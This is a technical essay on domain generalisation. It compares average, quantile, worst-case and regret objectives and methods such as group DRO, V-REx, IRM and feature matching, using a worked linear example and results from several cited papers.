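In 2011, Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, stated the problem this way. A distribution over domains, here called Q, generates the training domains independently, and each training domain then generates its own examples. The test domain is one more draw from Q, and the goal is to minimise the expected risk there:

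R_Q(f) = 𝔼_{e∼Q}[R^e(f)].

In their blood-cell application, each domain is a patient, and Q describes how patients differ.

In the linear example, suppose Q draws the gain β uniformly between 5 and 25. A new draw has zero probability of exactly matching a training gain, so the test domain differs from the training domains. The table compares the average risk with the worst-case risk over the same range.

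| Predictor | Average risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM, 0.185X1 + 0.054X2 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Lowest worst case, 0.618X1 + 0.046X2 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 |

Protecting against the extreme gains raises the average risk by about 0.10 and lowers the worst-case risk by about 0.21.

Blanchard and colleagues also let the predictor see unlabelled inputs from the new domain, which makes their setting closer to domain adaptation than to strict out-of-distribution prediction. These inputs can help a great deal. In the linear example, a learner with many training domains could learn how the best coefficients depend on the covariance of X1 and X2, which reveals the gain, even without knowing the three equations. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that if P(X) determines P(Y|X) in almost every domain, the best predictor of this kind does as well as one that knows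 the new domain's P(Y|X). The improvement in their experiment was tiny. After training on 10 patients, their method misclassified 2.29% of cells from 25 new patients, compared with 2.32% for a classifier trained on the pooled data.

### Why the average can be estimated

If the training domains are drawn from Q, they play the role that individual examples play in ordinary learning. For a predictor f fixed in advance, the mean risk over new domains drawn from Q is an unbiased estimate of R_Q(f). If the risks have a standard deviation of 0.05 across domains, the mean over 25 held-out domains has a standard error of 0.01.

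*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), the first version of *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, points out that the worst case usually has no unbiased estimate. In the linear example, suppose a gain of −200 has probability p and the remaining probability is split equally between gains of 10 and 20. The expected value of any estimate based on a fixed number of draws changes smoothly with p. But the ERM predictor's worst-case risk jumps from 0.285 when p is zero to 277.4 as soon as p is positive, so no such estimate can be unbiased for every p.

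Li and colleagues also bound the average risk. With n training domains, m examples in each and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds for every predictor in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

average risk ≤ training loss + 2𝓡_mn + 2𝓡_n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The Rademacher complexity 𝓡 measures how well the class of predictors can fit random noise in a sample of the given size. Two of the terms depend on the total number of examples, mn, and two depend only on the number of domains, n. Adding examples from the same hospitals shrinks only the first pair.

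With five hospitals, a million patients in each and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 1.99, even though the risk cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes nearly 2,000 hospitals. Because the bound must hold for every possible Q, the actual gap may be far smaller, but data from only five hospitals cannot guarantee that. The 2011 bound also contains terms that shrink only as the number of domains grows. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) prove a version that allows any dependence between examples within a domain, and every term in that version depends on the number of domains.

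The extra complexity term suggests that a learner needs a simpler predictor for new domains than for new examples from old ones. Li and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on fixed image features, varying the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. On all six benchmarks, the best penalty was stronger for unseen domains than for seen ones. With the larger of their two feature extractors, choosing the penalty on held-out domains rather than held-out images raised accuracy on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap benchmark, from 38.8% to 45.4%. It made almost no difference on some other benchmarks.

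### From the average to most domains

A low average does not rule out a high risk in some domains, but it limits how many such domains there can be. Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. For a new domain from Q, with probability at least 1 − κ,

R^e(f) ≤ mean + √((1 − κ)/κ) × standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the predictor's risk across domains. Suppose the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05. For 95% of domains, κ is 0.05, the multiplier is √19 ≈ 4.36, and the bound is about 0.32. The table also gives the much lower limits that apply if the risks follow a normal distribution.

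| Share of domains covered | Cantelli's bound | Limit if risks are normal |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 99.9% | 1.68 | 0.25 |

Lowering Cantelli's bound requires more assumptions about Q. For example, if just over one hospital in twenty has a risk just under 0.32 and the rest have a risk of about 0.09, the mean and standard deviation are still 0.10 and 0.05. The bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero. With this mean and standard deviation, it exceeds 1 once it has to cover more than about 99.7% of domains, which makes it useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

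The standard deviation of the risk across all domains is also unknown. Li and colleagues replace it with an upper limit, using the fact that the variance of the risk is at most its mean when the loss is between 0 and 1. If A is a bound on the average risk, the bound on the risk in a new domain is A + √((1 − κ)A/κ). With A = 0.10 and κ = 0.05, this is 1.48, which is uninformative because the risk can't exceed 1. To get a bound below 1 at this level of coverage, A has to be under about 0.048.

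Because this second bound rises whenever A does, the same penalty minimises both. Li and colleagues infer that validation on held-out domains can tune a predictor for both the average and the worst case. In their experiments, the best penalty for the worst held-out domain was very similar to the best one for the average. But the inference is about upper bounds, and the predictor with the lower average risk can still have the higher worst-case risk. This happens with ERM and the minimax predictor for gains between 5 and 25.

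### Minimising a quantile

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object to both targets. A predictor with a low average risk can fail badly in a large group of domains, while one built for the worst case may sacrifice accuracy to guard against domains that hardly ever occur. They propose choosing a probability α and minimising the α-quantile of the risk, which is the smallest t such that

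P_{e∼Q}(R^e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α.

With α = 0.9, the predictor's risk is at most t in 90% of domains. α = 0.5 gives the median, and α = 1 gives the worst case, ignoring domains of probability zero.

To estimate the quantile, their algorithm, EQRM, fits a smooth distribution to a predictor's risks in the training domains. If the fitted distribution is normal, the objective becomes

mean risk + Φ⁻¹(α) × standard deviation of risk,

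where Φ⁻¹(α) is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 1.64 for α = 0.95. This has the same form as Cantelli's bound with a smaller multiplier. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true quantiles for all predictors in a class at once, given enough domains and enough examples in each.

As α approaches 1, the multiplier goes to infinity, so the algorithm has to make the training domains' risks equal and then choose the lowest common risk, rather than minimise the largest training risk. The smoothed distribution has a tail beyond the largest observed risk. The user's choice of smoothing method determines how heavy that tail is, which adds another assumption about unseen domains.

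Eastwood and colleagues give conditions under which equal risks lead to the causal predictor, which is X1 in the linear example. The two training domains in that example do not satisfy these conditions. Among linear predictors with equal risks at β = 10 and β = 20, the best is 0.204X1 + 0.060X2. Its risk is 0.204 in both domains but 331.5 at β = −200, which is worse than ERM. With a third training gain, the best linear predictor with equal risks would be X1. The risk of any predictor that uses the instrument is quadratic in β, so it can take the same value at no more than two gains, and only multiples of X1 have equal risks at all three.

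The experiments on data sets with many domains test the quantile objective more directly. iWildCam contains animal photographs from 243 camera traps for training and 48 for testing. With α = 0.99, EQRM lowered the risk at the 90% quantile of test traps from ERM's 2.73 to 2.00, and the highest risk from 5.25 to 3.55. It also lowered the average risk from 1.31 to 0.99, which is surprising because ERM targets the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test traps may be too few to be representative, or may not come from the same distribution as the training traps.

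On OGB-MolPCBA, a molecular benchmark with more than 43,000 test domains, the same setting left the average almost unchanged (0.053 against 0.051) and cut the highest risk from 16.04 to 7.16. These domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the highest measured risk may partly reflect a few unusual molecules.

On Colored MNIST, EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy when training started from an ERM solution, compared with 27.9% for ERM and 72.1% for a model trained on grey digits. The test domain reverses the relation between colour and label, so it is hardly a typical draw from a distribution that produced the two training domains. The result therefore supports equalising risks more than it supports the guarantee about quantiles.

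### Noisy domains, baselines and regret

A quantile can exclude unlikely domains, but it does not solve the problem of noisy labels. Suppose the lowest achievable risk is 0.04 at one hospital and 0.30 at another with noisier labels. Predictor A has risks of 0.05 and 0.32, and predictor B has risks of 0.20 and 0.31. B has the lower worst-case risk because its risk is 0.01 lower at the noisy hospital, even though it is 0.15 higher at the other.

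Arjovsky acknowledges this problem and describes a remedy from robust optimisation: subtract a baseline r_e from the risk in each training domain and minimise the largest value of R^e(f) − r_e. Meinshausen and Bühlmann use the variance of the label as the baseline, which is the risk of the best constant prediction under squared loss. In the linear example, the variance of Y is 2 at every gain, so subtracting it would not change the ranking of predictors.

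Regret is a predictor's risk minus the lowest achievable risk at the same hospital. Predictor A's largest regret is 0.02 and B's is 0.16, so A is better by this measure. But a company can estimate the lowest achievable risk only at hospitals where it has labels. At the sixth hospital, both the predictor's risk and the lowest achievable risk are unknown, so regret is no easier to compute than worst-case risk.

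*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the objective in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In one task, a simulated mouse has to find cheese in a maze. Each maze layout, called a level, serves as a domain. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that always goes there earns almost as much reward as one that looks for the cheese, but it fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

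Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. Ignoring the cheese in those levels lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce a policy (the rule by which the agent acts) that always goes to the corner. Minimax regret instead minimizes the policy's largest regret on any level, where regret is how far its reward falls short of the best possible. An adversary that looks for high regret will keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within 0.01 of the optimum for this objective is within 0.01 of the best possible reward under any distribution of levels.

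The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level. One policy can then be optimal in every maze, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero. In the linear example, the learner does not see the gain. If the gain could be 30 or −30, no linear predictor has a worst-case regret below about 0.999.

In the cheese task, training on randomly sampled levels worked only when the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of them, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. Estimating regret was harder in a more complex task with keys and chests. There, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate the best possible reward, but did well when given the exact value. The same paper finds that maximising the worst-case reward, without a baseline, can fail when some levels, similar to the noisy hospital, offer little reward to any policy.

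These results support using regret to give rare training domains more weight, but they do not cover unseen domains. When the cheese was always in the corner in the sampled levels, regret-based training worked only if the adversary could edit mazes to put it elsewhere.

### Are the training domains a random sample?

Arjovsky accepts that averaging over a known distribution of domains "would make perfect sense". He doubts that prior knowledge can often be written as such a distribution, and adds that the calculations would often be intractable even if it could. Blanchard's approach partly answers both points because it needs only draws from Q, not a formula for it. The remaining objection is that such draws may not be available.

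Most benchmarks have few domains. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang count at most six in each DomainBed dataset, and prove that the number of training domains any learner needs grows as the target error shrinks. They also generated versions of Colored MNIST in which the link between colour and label varied at random across training domains. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with 4 training domains to 72.3% with 10 and 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. The test domain was in the middle of the training range, with no link between colour and label. The experiment therefore shows that more training domains help in a typical test domain, but not whether they help in an extreme one.

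Researchers also don't usually choose domains at random. Eastwood and colleagues concede that domains are rarely drawn independently in practice because hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers. They suggest randomly selecting 100 US hospitals, training on their data and then deploying the system across the country.

Random selection would also allow a check that assumes nothing about the shape of the risk distribution. If a new hospital's risk is at most t with probability below α, then n randomly chosen hospitals all have risk at most t with probability below αⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, the largest risk among 59 held-out hospitals is, with 95% confidence, an upper limit for at least 95% of hospitals. A limit for 99% of hospitals requires 299 at the same confidence, and no number of draws gives a limit for all hospitals. The check also assumes that each hospital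 has enough patients to measure its risk accurately, and it does not apply to hospitals that open later.

Arjovsky makes a related criticism of ERM, which is close to the best method for the average when the learner knows nothing else about Q. He thinks ERM makes too strong an assumption by treating training and test domains as draws from one distribution, and that it also ignores any structure they share. In the linear example, domains differ only in β, and a learner that used this fact could reject the instrument after seeing two gains.

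Even with a perfect random sample of domains, the average may be a poor target, because the rarest domains can matter most. Suppose one hospital in 1,000 has a reversed gain of −200 and the others are split equally between gains of 10 and 20. The ERM predictor has an average risk of 0.46, which is lower than X1's risk of 1, even though its risk at the reversed hospitals is 277.4. X1 has the lower average risk only if more than about 1 in 340 hospitals are reversed.

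A quantile can be even less sensitive than the average to rare high-risk domains. If one hospital in 200 is reversed, ERM's average risk rises to 1.57, which is higher than X1's. ERM's 99% quantile is still 0.285, which is lower than X1's, because the reversed hospitals all fall in the worst 1%, which the quantile excludes. The superquantile, which averages the risk over that worst 1%, would be about 139 for ERM, so X1 would be the better choice by that measure.

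The choice of target depends partly on whether good results in one domain can make up for bad results in another. For a company forecasting sales in hundreds of shops, small errors in most shops can offset a large error in one, so the average is a good target. But a patient misdiagnosed at the reversed hospital isn't helped by accurate diagnoses at the other 199.

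## What do practical methods minimise instead?

Minimising an average or a quantile of the risk instead of the worst case changes the goal. Most methods for out-of-distribution prediction keep the worst-case test risk as the goal but minimise a surrogate objective, a quantity that the training data determine. They rely on an assumption to connect the surrogate to the worst-case test risk.

The table shows what the main surrogates choose in the linear example, given unlimited data from β = 10 and β = 20.

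| What the method asks for | Linear predictor | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk (ERM) | 0.185X1 + 0.054X2 | 0.285 | 0.084 | 277.4 |
| Lowest maximum risk | 0.204X1 + 0.060X2 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 331.5 |
| Equal risks | 0.204X1 + 0.060X2 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 331.5 |
| Invariance (IRM), one solution | X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invariance (IRM), tied solution | −0.796X1 + 0.060X2 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 358.1 |
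| Matched feature distributions | X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### The largest training risk

The simplest surrogate puts the training domains where the test domains should be:

min_f max_{e ∈ E_tr} R^e(f).

This is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). It is exactly the right objective if the test domains are mixtures of the training domains, as shown earlier.

In the linear example, ERM has a higher risk at β = 10 than at β = 20, so group DRO accepts a higher risk at β = 20 to lower the risk at β = 10 until the two are equal. The quantile method EQRM approaches the same predictor as α approaches 1. This predictor relies on the instrument slightly more than ERM does, so it does even worse at β = −200.

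Arjovsky explains why this was bound to happen. Under mild conditions, the predictor with the lowest maximum risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Here the weights are 0.67 on β = 10 and 0.33 on β = 20, so group DRO does what ERM would do if the first hospital had sent about twice as many patients as the second. For any weights, the best coefficient on the instrument is

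b = m / (m² + 2v + 1),

where m and v are the weighted mean and variance of the training gains. If all the training gains are positive, so is b, and no reweighting will ever remove the instrument.

This is why Arjovsky distinguishes robustness as a goal from robust optimisation as a method, which can only interpolate between the training domains. To reach β = −200, a learner has to detect that the relation between X2 and Y changed between 10 and 20 and infer that it might change further, but the maximum of the two risks doesn't contain that information.

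Subtracting the lowest achievable risk from the risk at each training gain does not help here either. Both lowest risks are below 0.01, so minimising the largest regret gives the same coefficients to two decimal places.

Most applications of group DRO use neural networks. Freni and colleagues adapt it to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. For regression, each tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each. Their simplest version grows the trees as usual, then resets the constants to minimise the largest training risk. Other versions also change how the trees divide the inputs.

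A simulation with three training domains compared each method's predictions with the function that minimises the largest risk. The mean integrated squared error was 2.25 for the proposed forest, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for group DRO with a neural network. Part of group DRO's weakness in practice may therefore come from the optimisation rather than the objective.

Freni and colleagues also state a guarantee that extends somewhat beyond mixtures. If every domain has the same input distribution and noise variance, the largest training risk bounds the risk in any domain whose expected label, as a function of the inputs, is a weighted average of those in the training domains. The guarantee does not cover the linear example, because changing the gain changes the distribution of X2.

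### Equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, allow negative weights. They take the worst case over all combinations of the training risks whose weights add up to 1 and are each at least −c. With m training domains, this equals

(1 + mc) max_e R^e(f) − c Σ_e R^e(f).

Setting c = 0 gives group DRO. As c grows, any difference between the training risks becomes more expensive, and in the limit the risks have to be equal. Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version more stable in practice. This version, V-REx, minimises

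Σ_e R^e(f) + k · Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f)),

where k sets the strength of the penalty and k = 0 gives ERM.

The assumption behind the first formula is that the test domains are combinations of the training domains with weights no lower than −c. This can be true in the cow example. With c = 7, the combinations include the third country, and the objective gives the background rule a value of 0.9, its actual risk there.

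Equal risks are even more useful in that example, because the risk of any predictor is a linear function of the share of animals on their usual background. A predictor with equal risks at 80% and 90% therefore has the same risk at every share, including 50%, where the background carries no information about the label. So the best predictor with equal risks is the best one that ignores the background, and two training domains are enough to find it.

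They are not enough in the linear example, where the group DRO predictor already has equal risks at both gains. Its variance penalty is therefore zero, and V-REx approaches it as k grows. The formula with negative weights selects it for every c, because every combination of its two risks is 0.204 and no linear predictor can get the 0.67/0.33 average below that.

A third training gain changes this, because the risk is quadratic in β. At β = 15 the group DRO predictor has a risk of only 0.024. This doesn't affect the group DRO objective, which depends only on the maximum risk, but it adds to the variance that V-REx penalises. With gains of 10, 15 and 20, though, X1 has a lower V-REx objective than the group DRO predictor only when the penalty weight k is above about 360. Krueger and colleagues use the same argument about quadratics to prove that, in linear causal models, a predictor must have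 the causal coefficients if its risks are equal across three distinct interventions on each input. Each intervention fixes the input at a constant.

Equal risks are the wrong requirement when some domains are noisier than others. Suppose the noise U has variance 1 at one training hospital and 2 at another. X1 then has a risk of 1 at the first and 2 at the second, so every multiple of X1 has unequal risks. A strict penalty on unequal risks would therefore rule out X1, the predictor we want. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this, and V-REx did poorly in their linear simulations with unequal noise.

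On Colored MNIST, which uses the same 80%, 90% and 10% shares as the cow example, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 22.3% for Group DRO, 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for a model trained on grey digits. This fits the argument about linear risks, but Krueger and colleagues used hyperparameters that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned on the test domain. With training-domain validation in DomainBed, V-REx scored 52.1%, level with ERM. Even when the objective is right, the training data may give no reason to set k high enough.

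### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps features whose best regression coefficient is the same in every domain. If we regress Y on X2 alone, the best coefficient is 2β/(2β² + 1), which is about 0.100 at β = 10 and 0.050 at β = 20. If we regress Y on X1 alone, the best coefficient is 1 at every gain, so IRM keeps X1.

Formally, it splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into a prediction. (Arjovsky calls w a classifier even when the label is a number.) The two-level problem is

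min over Φ and w of Σ_{e ∈ E_tr} R^e(w∘Φ), such that w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄, for every e ∈ E_tr.

In words, the same w has to be the best possible use of the features in every training domain at once.

Arjovsky proves a bound that connects this to the test risk. Suppose that the distribution of the label given the features differs by at most δ, in total variation, between any two domains in E_all. Suppose also that the loss never exceeds C, and that in some training domain the expected loss is at most ε at every value of the features. Then the risk in every domain is at most ε + Cδ.

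The guarantee depends on δ being small over E_all, but IRM can only make it small over E_tr. In the cow example, the background rule has an ε of 0.1 in the second country. Over all three countries δ is 0.8, because 90% of grassy pictures show a cow in the second and 10% in the third. The bound ε + δ is therefore 0.9, which is exact. A learner that has seen only the first two countries would measure δ as 0.1 and calculate a bound of 0.2.

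The two-level problem is hard to solve because checking each candidate Φ means solving another optimisation problem in every domain. Arjovsky shows that a simpler alternative, penalising the distance between w and the best classifier in each domain, behaves badly. If Φ outputs X1 and cX2, then at β = 10 the best weight on cX2 is 0.099/c, which grows without limit as c shrinks towards zero. At c = 0, X2 drops out of Φ's output and the penalty suddenly falls to zero, so gradient descent has little chance of finding that point.

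His practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at w = 1, lets Φ output the prediction itself, and penalises the slope of the risk at that point:

min_Φ Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

If the slope is zero in a domain, rescaling the prediction would not lower the risk there. For the squared loss, a zero slope means 𝔼[(Y − f)f] = 0, so the error is uncorrelated with the prediction.

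### A second solution

Take f = aX1 + bX2 in the linear example. The condition becomes

a + 2bβ = a² + 2abβ + b²(2β² + 1).

Subtracting the equation for β = 10 from the one for β = 20 shows that either b = 0 or a = 1 − 30b. If b = 0, then a is 0, which gives the zero predictor, or 1, which gives X1. If a = 1 − 30b, substituting back gives b = 10/167 and a = −133/167, or about 0.060 and −0.796.

This is a bad predictor because it treats the risk factor as protective, and its risk at β = −200 is 358.1. But it passes the test in both training domains, where its risks, 267/167 and 67/167, average exactly 1. So it ties with X1, and IRM does not rank either above the other.

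The predictor is 0.060 times X2 − 13.3X1, the feature that looked invariant by accident, so it also satisfies the two-level form, and the shortcut of using a scalar w is not at fault. Toyota and Fukumizu's stricter test, which compares the label's whole distribution, rules the predictor out. Their proof also requires that the training domains together cover every value of the invariant features, and that Φ have at least as many dimensions as those features.

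Arjovsky writes that IRM with these two training domains gives a predictor that works for every β. But his theorem for linear IRM requires at least d − r + d/r training domains in general position, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. Here that is three. Three distinct values of β are enough, because the condition is quadratic in β and can hold at all three only if b = 0.

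With only two domains, there are two partial fixes. One is to require equal risks as well. Equal risks require a = 2 − 30b or b = 0, and IRM requires a = 1 − 30b or b = 0, so only X1 and the zero predictor satisfy both. Requiring equal risks fails again when the noise differs between hospitals. The other fix is to keep λ finite, which happens to break the tie. The penalty is unusually flat around X1, so moving slightly away from X1 lowers the training risk while barely raising the penalty. At λ = 10,000 the best predictor has b of about 0.0013 and a risk of about 1.6 at β = −200. That is far better than ERM, but b never reaches zero, so the worst-case risk over all real β is still infinite. The penalty is also not convex, so training may settle near the bad solution, depending on where it starts.

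The scalar shortcut does matter in other settings. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, X1 for the digit's shape and X2 for its colour. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In one case, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the training domains and 10% in the test domain. The two-level form selects a predictor based on shape alone, but the scalar form selects 0.625X1 + 0.331X2. In the test domain, the losses (half the squared error) are 0.18 for the two-level form, 0.28 for ERM, which ignores domains, and 0.38 for the scalar form, which is the practical version of IRM.

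More training domains would not help, because 0.625X1 + 0.331X2 passes the scalar test however colour relates to the label. Solving the equations shows that such a predictor exists only if shape agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, the benchmark that made IRM well known, shape agrees 75% of the time, so this failure cannot occur there.

### How many domains does IRM need?

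Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a more precise answer for one model of classification. Each input combines invariant features, which have the same relation to the label in every domain, with d_e environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. The features are normally distributed given the label, and the learner has unlimited data from each training domain.

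If the mixing is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when the number of training domains exceeds d_e. With d_e domains or fewer, its solution uses environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. The exact threshold is specific to their model. The linear example, a regression problem, has one spurious feature but needs three gains. The result seems to me to generalise only in one direction, in that a handful of domains is very unlikely to be enough for images, where backgrounds, lighting and cameras can vary in hundreds of ways.

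The result is worse if the mixing is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost minimises the penalised objective and is nearly identical to the best invariant predictor on the training distribution. In a domain whose environmental features are far enough from those seen in training, it behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the relation between these features and the label is also reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero.

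Krueger and colleagues object that this only shows that a bad solution exists. Some parameter settings of a neural network also fit the training set perfectly but fail on new data from the same distribution, and training usually avoids them. This is a fair reply to the claim that IRM must fail in practice. But in making it, they concede that the objective alone doesn't separate good solutions from bad ones, so any success depends on which solution training finds.

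### Matching the distribution of features

Another family of methods looks for features whose distribution is the same in every domain. The marginal form requires P(Φ(X)) to match. It comes from domain adaptation, where it needs no labels from the test domain. The conditional form requires P(Φ(X) | Y) to match, so that pictures of cows have the same feature distribution in every country, and so do pictures of camels.

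Both forms do well in the linear example. Given Y, the mean of X2 is βY, which changes with the gain, while the distribution of X1 stays the same. A linear feature aX1 + bX2 therefore passes the conditional test at two different gains only if b = 0, so the learner can use only X1. Multiples of X2 − 30X1 also pass the marginal test, because X2 − 30X1 has variance 501 at both gains. But its covariance with Y is −10 at one gain and 10 at the other, so it is useless on the pooled data and the learner again uses X1.

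This success depends on X1 having the same distribution everywhere. Arjovsky changes the example so that the mean of X1 is 1 in the domain with β = 10 and 2 in the domain with β = 20, as if the second hospital's patients had more of the risk factor. Y is still X1 plus noise, but X1 now fails the marginal test because its distribution differs between the hospitals. It fails the conditional test too, because the mean of X1 given Y is halfway between Y and the mean of X1, which differs between the hospitals. Only constant features pass the conditional test, and they are useless for predicting Y. IRM would still accept X1, because the best way to predict Y from X1 is the same in both hospitals.

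The conditional form assumes that useful features keep their distribution given the label. This is plausible when a disease causes its symptoms and only the frequency of the disease changes. The marginal form is then the wrong choice, because a feature that detects the disease well must become more common when the disease does.

### Features that encode the domain

IRM compares domains only at values of the features Φ that occur in more than one domain. If the domains share no values of Φ, the invariance condition holds without constraining anything. In the extreme case, Φ only identifies the domain, and the classifier can be optimal in every domain by giving each its own prediction.

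Guo and colleagues built a dataset of coloured digits, CMNIST+, that makes such a feature attractive. Digits 0–4 form class 1 and digits 5–9 form class 0. There are two training domains and one test domain. Class 1 makes up 90% of the first training domain and 10% of the second, so the domain predicts the label 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape.

An image's colour indicates its domain. Each image has the usual colour for its class and domain with probability ρ, and each of the other two colours with probability (1 − ρ)/2.

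| Domain | Share of class 1 | Colours of class 1 | Colours of class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 90% | usually green | usually red |
| Second training domain | 10% | usually blue | usually red |
| Test domain | 50% | 80% red, 10% green, 10% blue | 20% red, 40% green, 40% blue |

At ρ = 0.9, about 94% of green images come from the first domain. A model could use colour to guess the domain and then predict that domain's majority class. This gives 88.3% accuracy in training, compared with 75% for using shape, but only 35% in the test domain. Using colour to predict the class directly gives 92.5% in training and 20% in the test domain. At ρ = 0.7, guessing the domain gives 74.8% in training, so it beats shape there only when ρ is above about 0.7.

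The original Colored MNIST does not create this incentive. Its two training domains have equal numbers of both classes and similar colours, so colour gives little information about the domain. When Guo and colleagues gradually changed the training data from Colored MNIST to CMNIST+, IRM's accuracy also fell gradually.

Balancing the classes within each domain didn't help, even though it makes the domain uninformative about the label. Colour still predicts the class, with green marking class 1 in one domain and blue marking it in the other, so the two domains still overlap little on the colours that matter.

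Guo and colleagues instead add conditional matching to IRM. A feature that encodes the domain is distributed differently across domains, even within one class, so matching penalises it. They measure the mismatch in two ways. The first is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's average over one domain's features and its average over another's, for any function in a suitable set. The second trains another network to identify the domain from the features and the label, and trains the features to make this as hard as possible.

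The table gives accuracy in the test domain, averaged over ten runs. Guo and colleagues chose models by validation loss in the training domains.

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Conditional matching alone (second network) | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM with maximum mean discrepancy | 67.1% | 58.5% | 49.0% |
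| IRM with second network | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Oracle trained on grey digits | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

At ρ = 0.8 the better combination closes most of the gap between IRM and the oracle. At ρ = 0.9 there is no gain, and all three versions of IRM are at about 49%, roughly what guessing would give with two equally common classes. Guo and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but their numbers support this only for the two lower values of ρ.

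They do not explain the loss, but the way they selected models may be one reason for it. A model that uses colour has a lower validation loss than one that uses shape, and its advantage grows with ρ, so validation on the training domains favours the wrong model just when the penalty matters most. Matching alone does almost nothing, although in principle it should reject colour, whose distribution given class 1 differs sharply between the training domains. Red marks class 0 in both domains, so a feature that only separates red from other colours passes the conditional test perfectly. IRM can penalise this feature to some extent, because the share of class 1 among red images differs between the domains.

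Krueger and colleagues found something similar when they changed Colored MNIST so that the training domains also differed in their classes, digits or shades of colour. They tried 340 hyperparameter settings at each level of difference. When the domains barely overlapped, IRM never exceeded 50% accuracy in the test domain. V-REx did so in only 4.4% of settings when the domains differed in classes, 23.7% when they differed in digits and 2.0% when they differed in shades of colour. V-REx may have sometimes succeeded because comparing risks doesn't require the domains to share any feature values.

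### Choosing which invariance to enforce

These surrogates can contradict each other, as Arjovsky's example with a shifting risk factor shows, so a user has to know something about how the data arise before choosing one. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to make the choice from the data. They consider three causal structures and pair each with a condition:

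- If the label causes the inputs, the features should be independent of the domain given the label, which is conditional matching.
- If the inputs cause the label and a hidden variable affects the inputs, the label should be independent of the domain given the features, which is the stricter form of IRM.
- If a hidden variable affects both the label and some of the inputs, the features should be independent of the domain, which is marginal matching.

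SaCRL measures how badly a representation violates each condition and gives more weight to the condition that the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. Enforcing a wrong condition should destroy useful information, so the violation of that condition should stay high. In the reported experiments, SaCRL recovers the true structure in synthetic data and beats methods with a fixed condition on Colored MNIST.

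The theory requires training domains that differ enough to tell the three structures apart. If only the gain changes in the linear example, X1 satisfies all three conditions, so it makes no difference which one is used. If the mean of X1 also changes, X1 satisfies only the IRM condition, so choosing the right condition can help. But a feature that encodes the domain also satisfies the IRM condition, because the domain adds no information about the label once the features reveal it. Choosing the right condition therefore does not close the loophole that CMNIST+ exposes.

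## What does a score on a held-out domain say about the worst case?

Every surrogate objective depends on an assumption about unseen domains, so researchers test their predictors on domains left out of training. Guo and colleagues note that researchers often test on one strongly different domain and use the risk there as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

Suppose a researcher tests on a finite set T of domains from E_ts. For any fixed predictor f,

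max_{e ∈ T} R^e(f) ≤ sup_{e ∈ E_ts} R^e(f),

because the supremum covers every domain in T and usually others too. The two sides are equal only if T includes a domain that is as hard for f as any in E_ts. A test can therefore show that a predictor's worst case is bad, but not that it is good.

We also cannot rank two predictors from lower bounds alone. In the linear example, a test at β = −200 shows that the worst-case risk is at least 277.4 for the ERM predictor and at least 1 for X1. To conclude that X1 is better, we need an upper bound on its worst-case risk. That bound comes from assuming that the equations for X1 and Y hold in every domain, not from the test.

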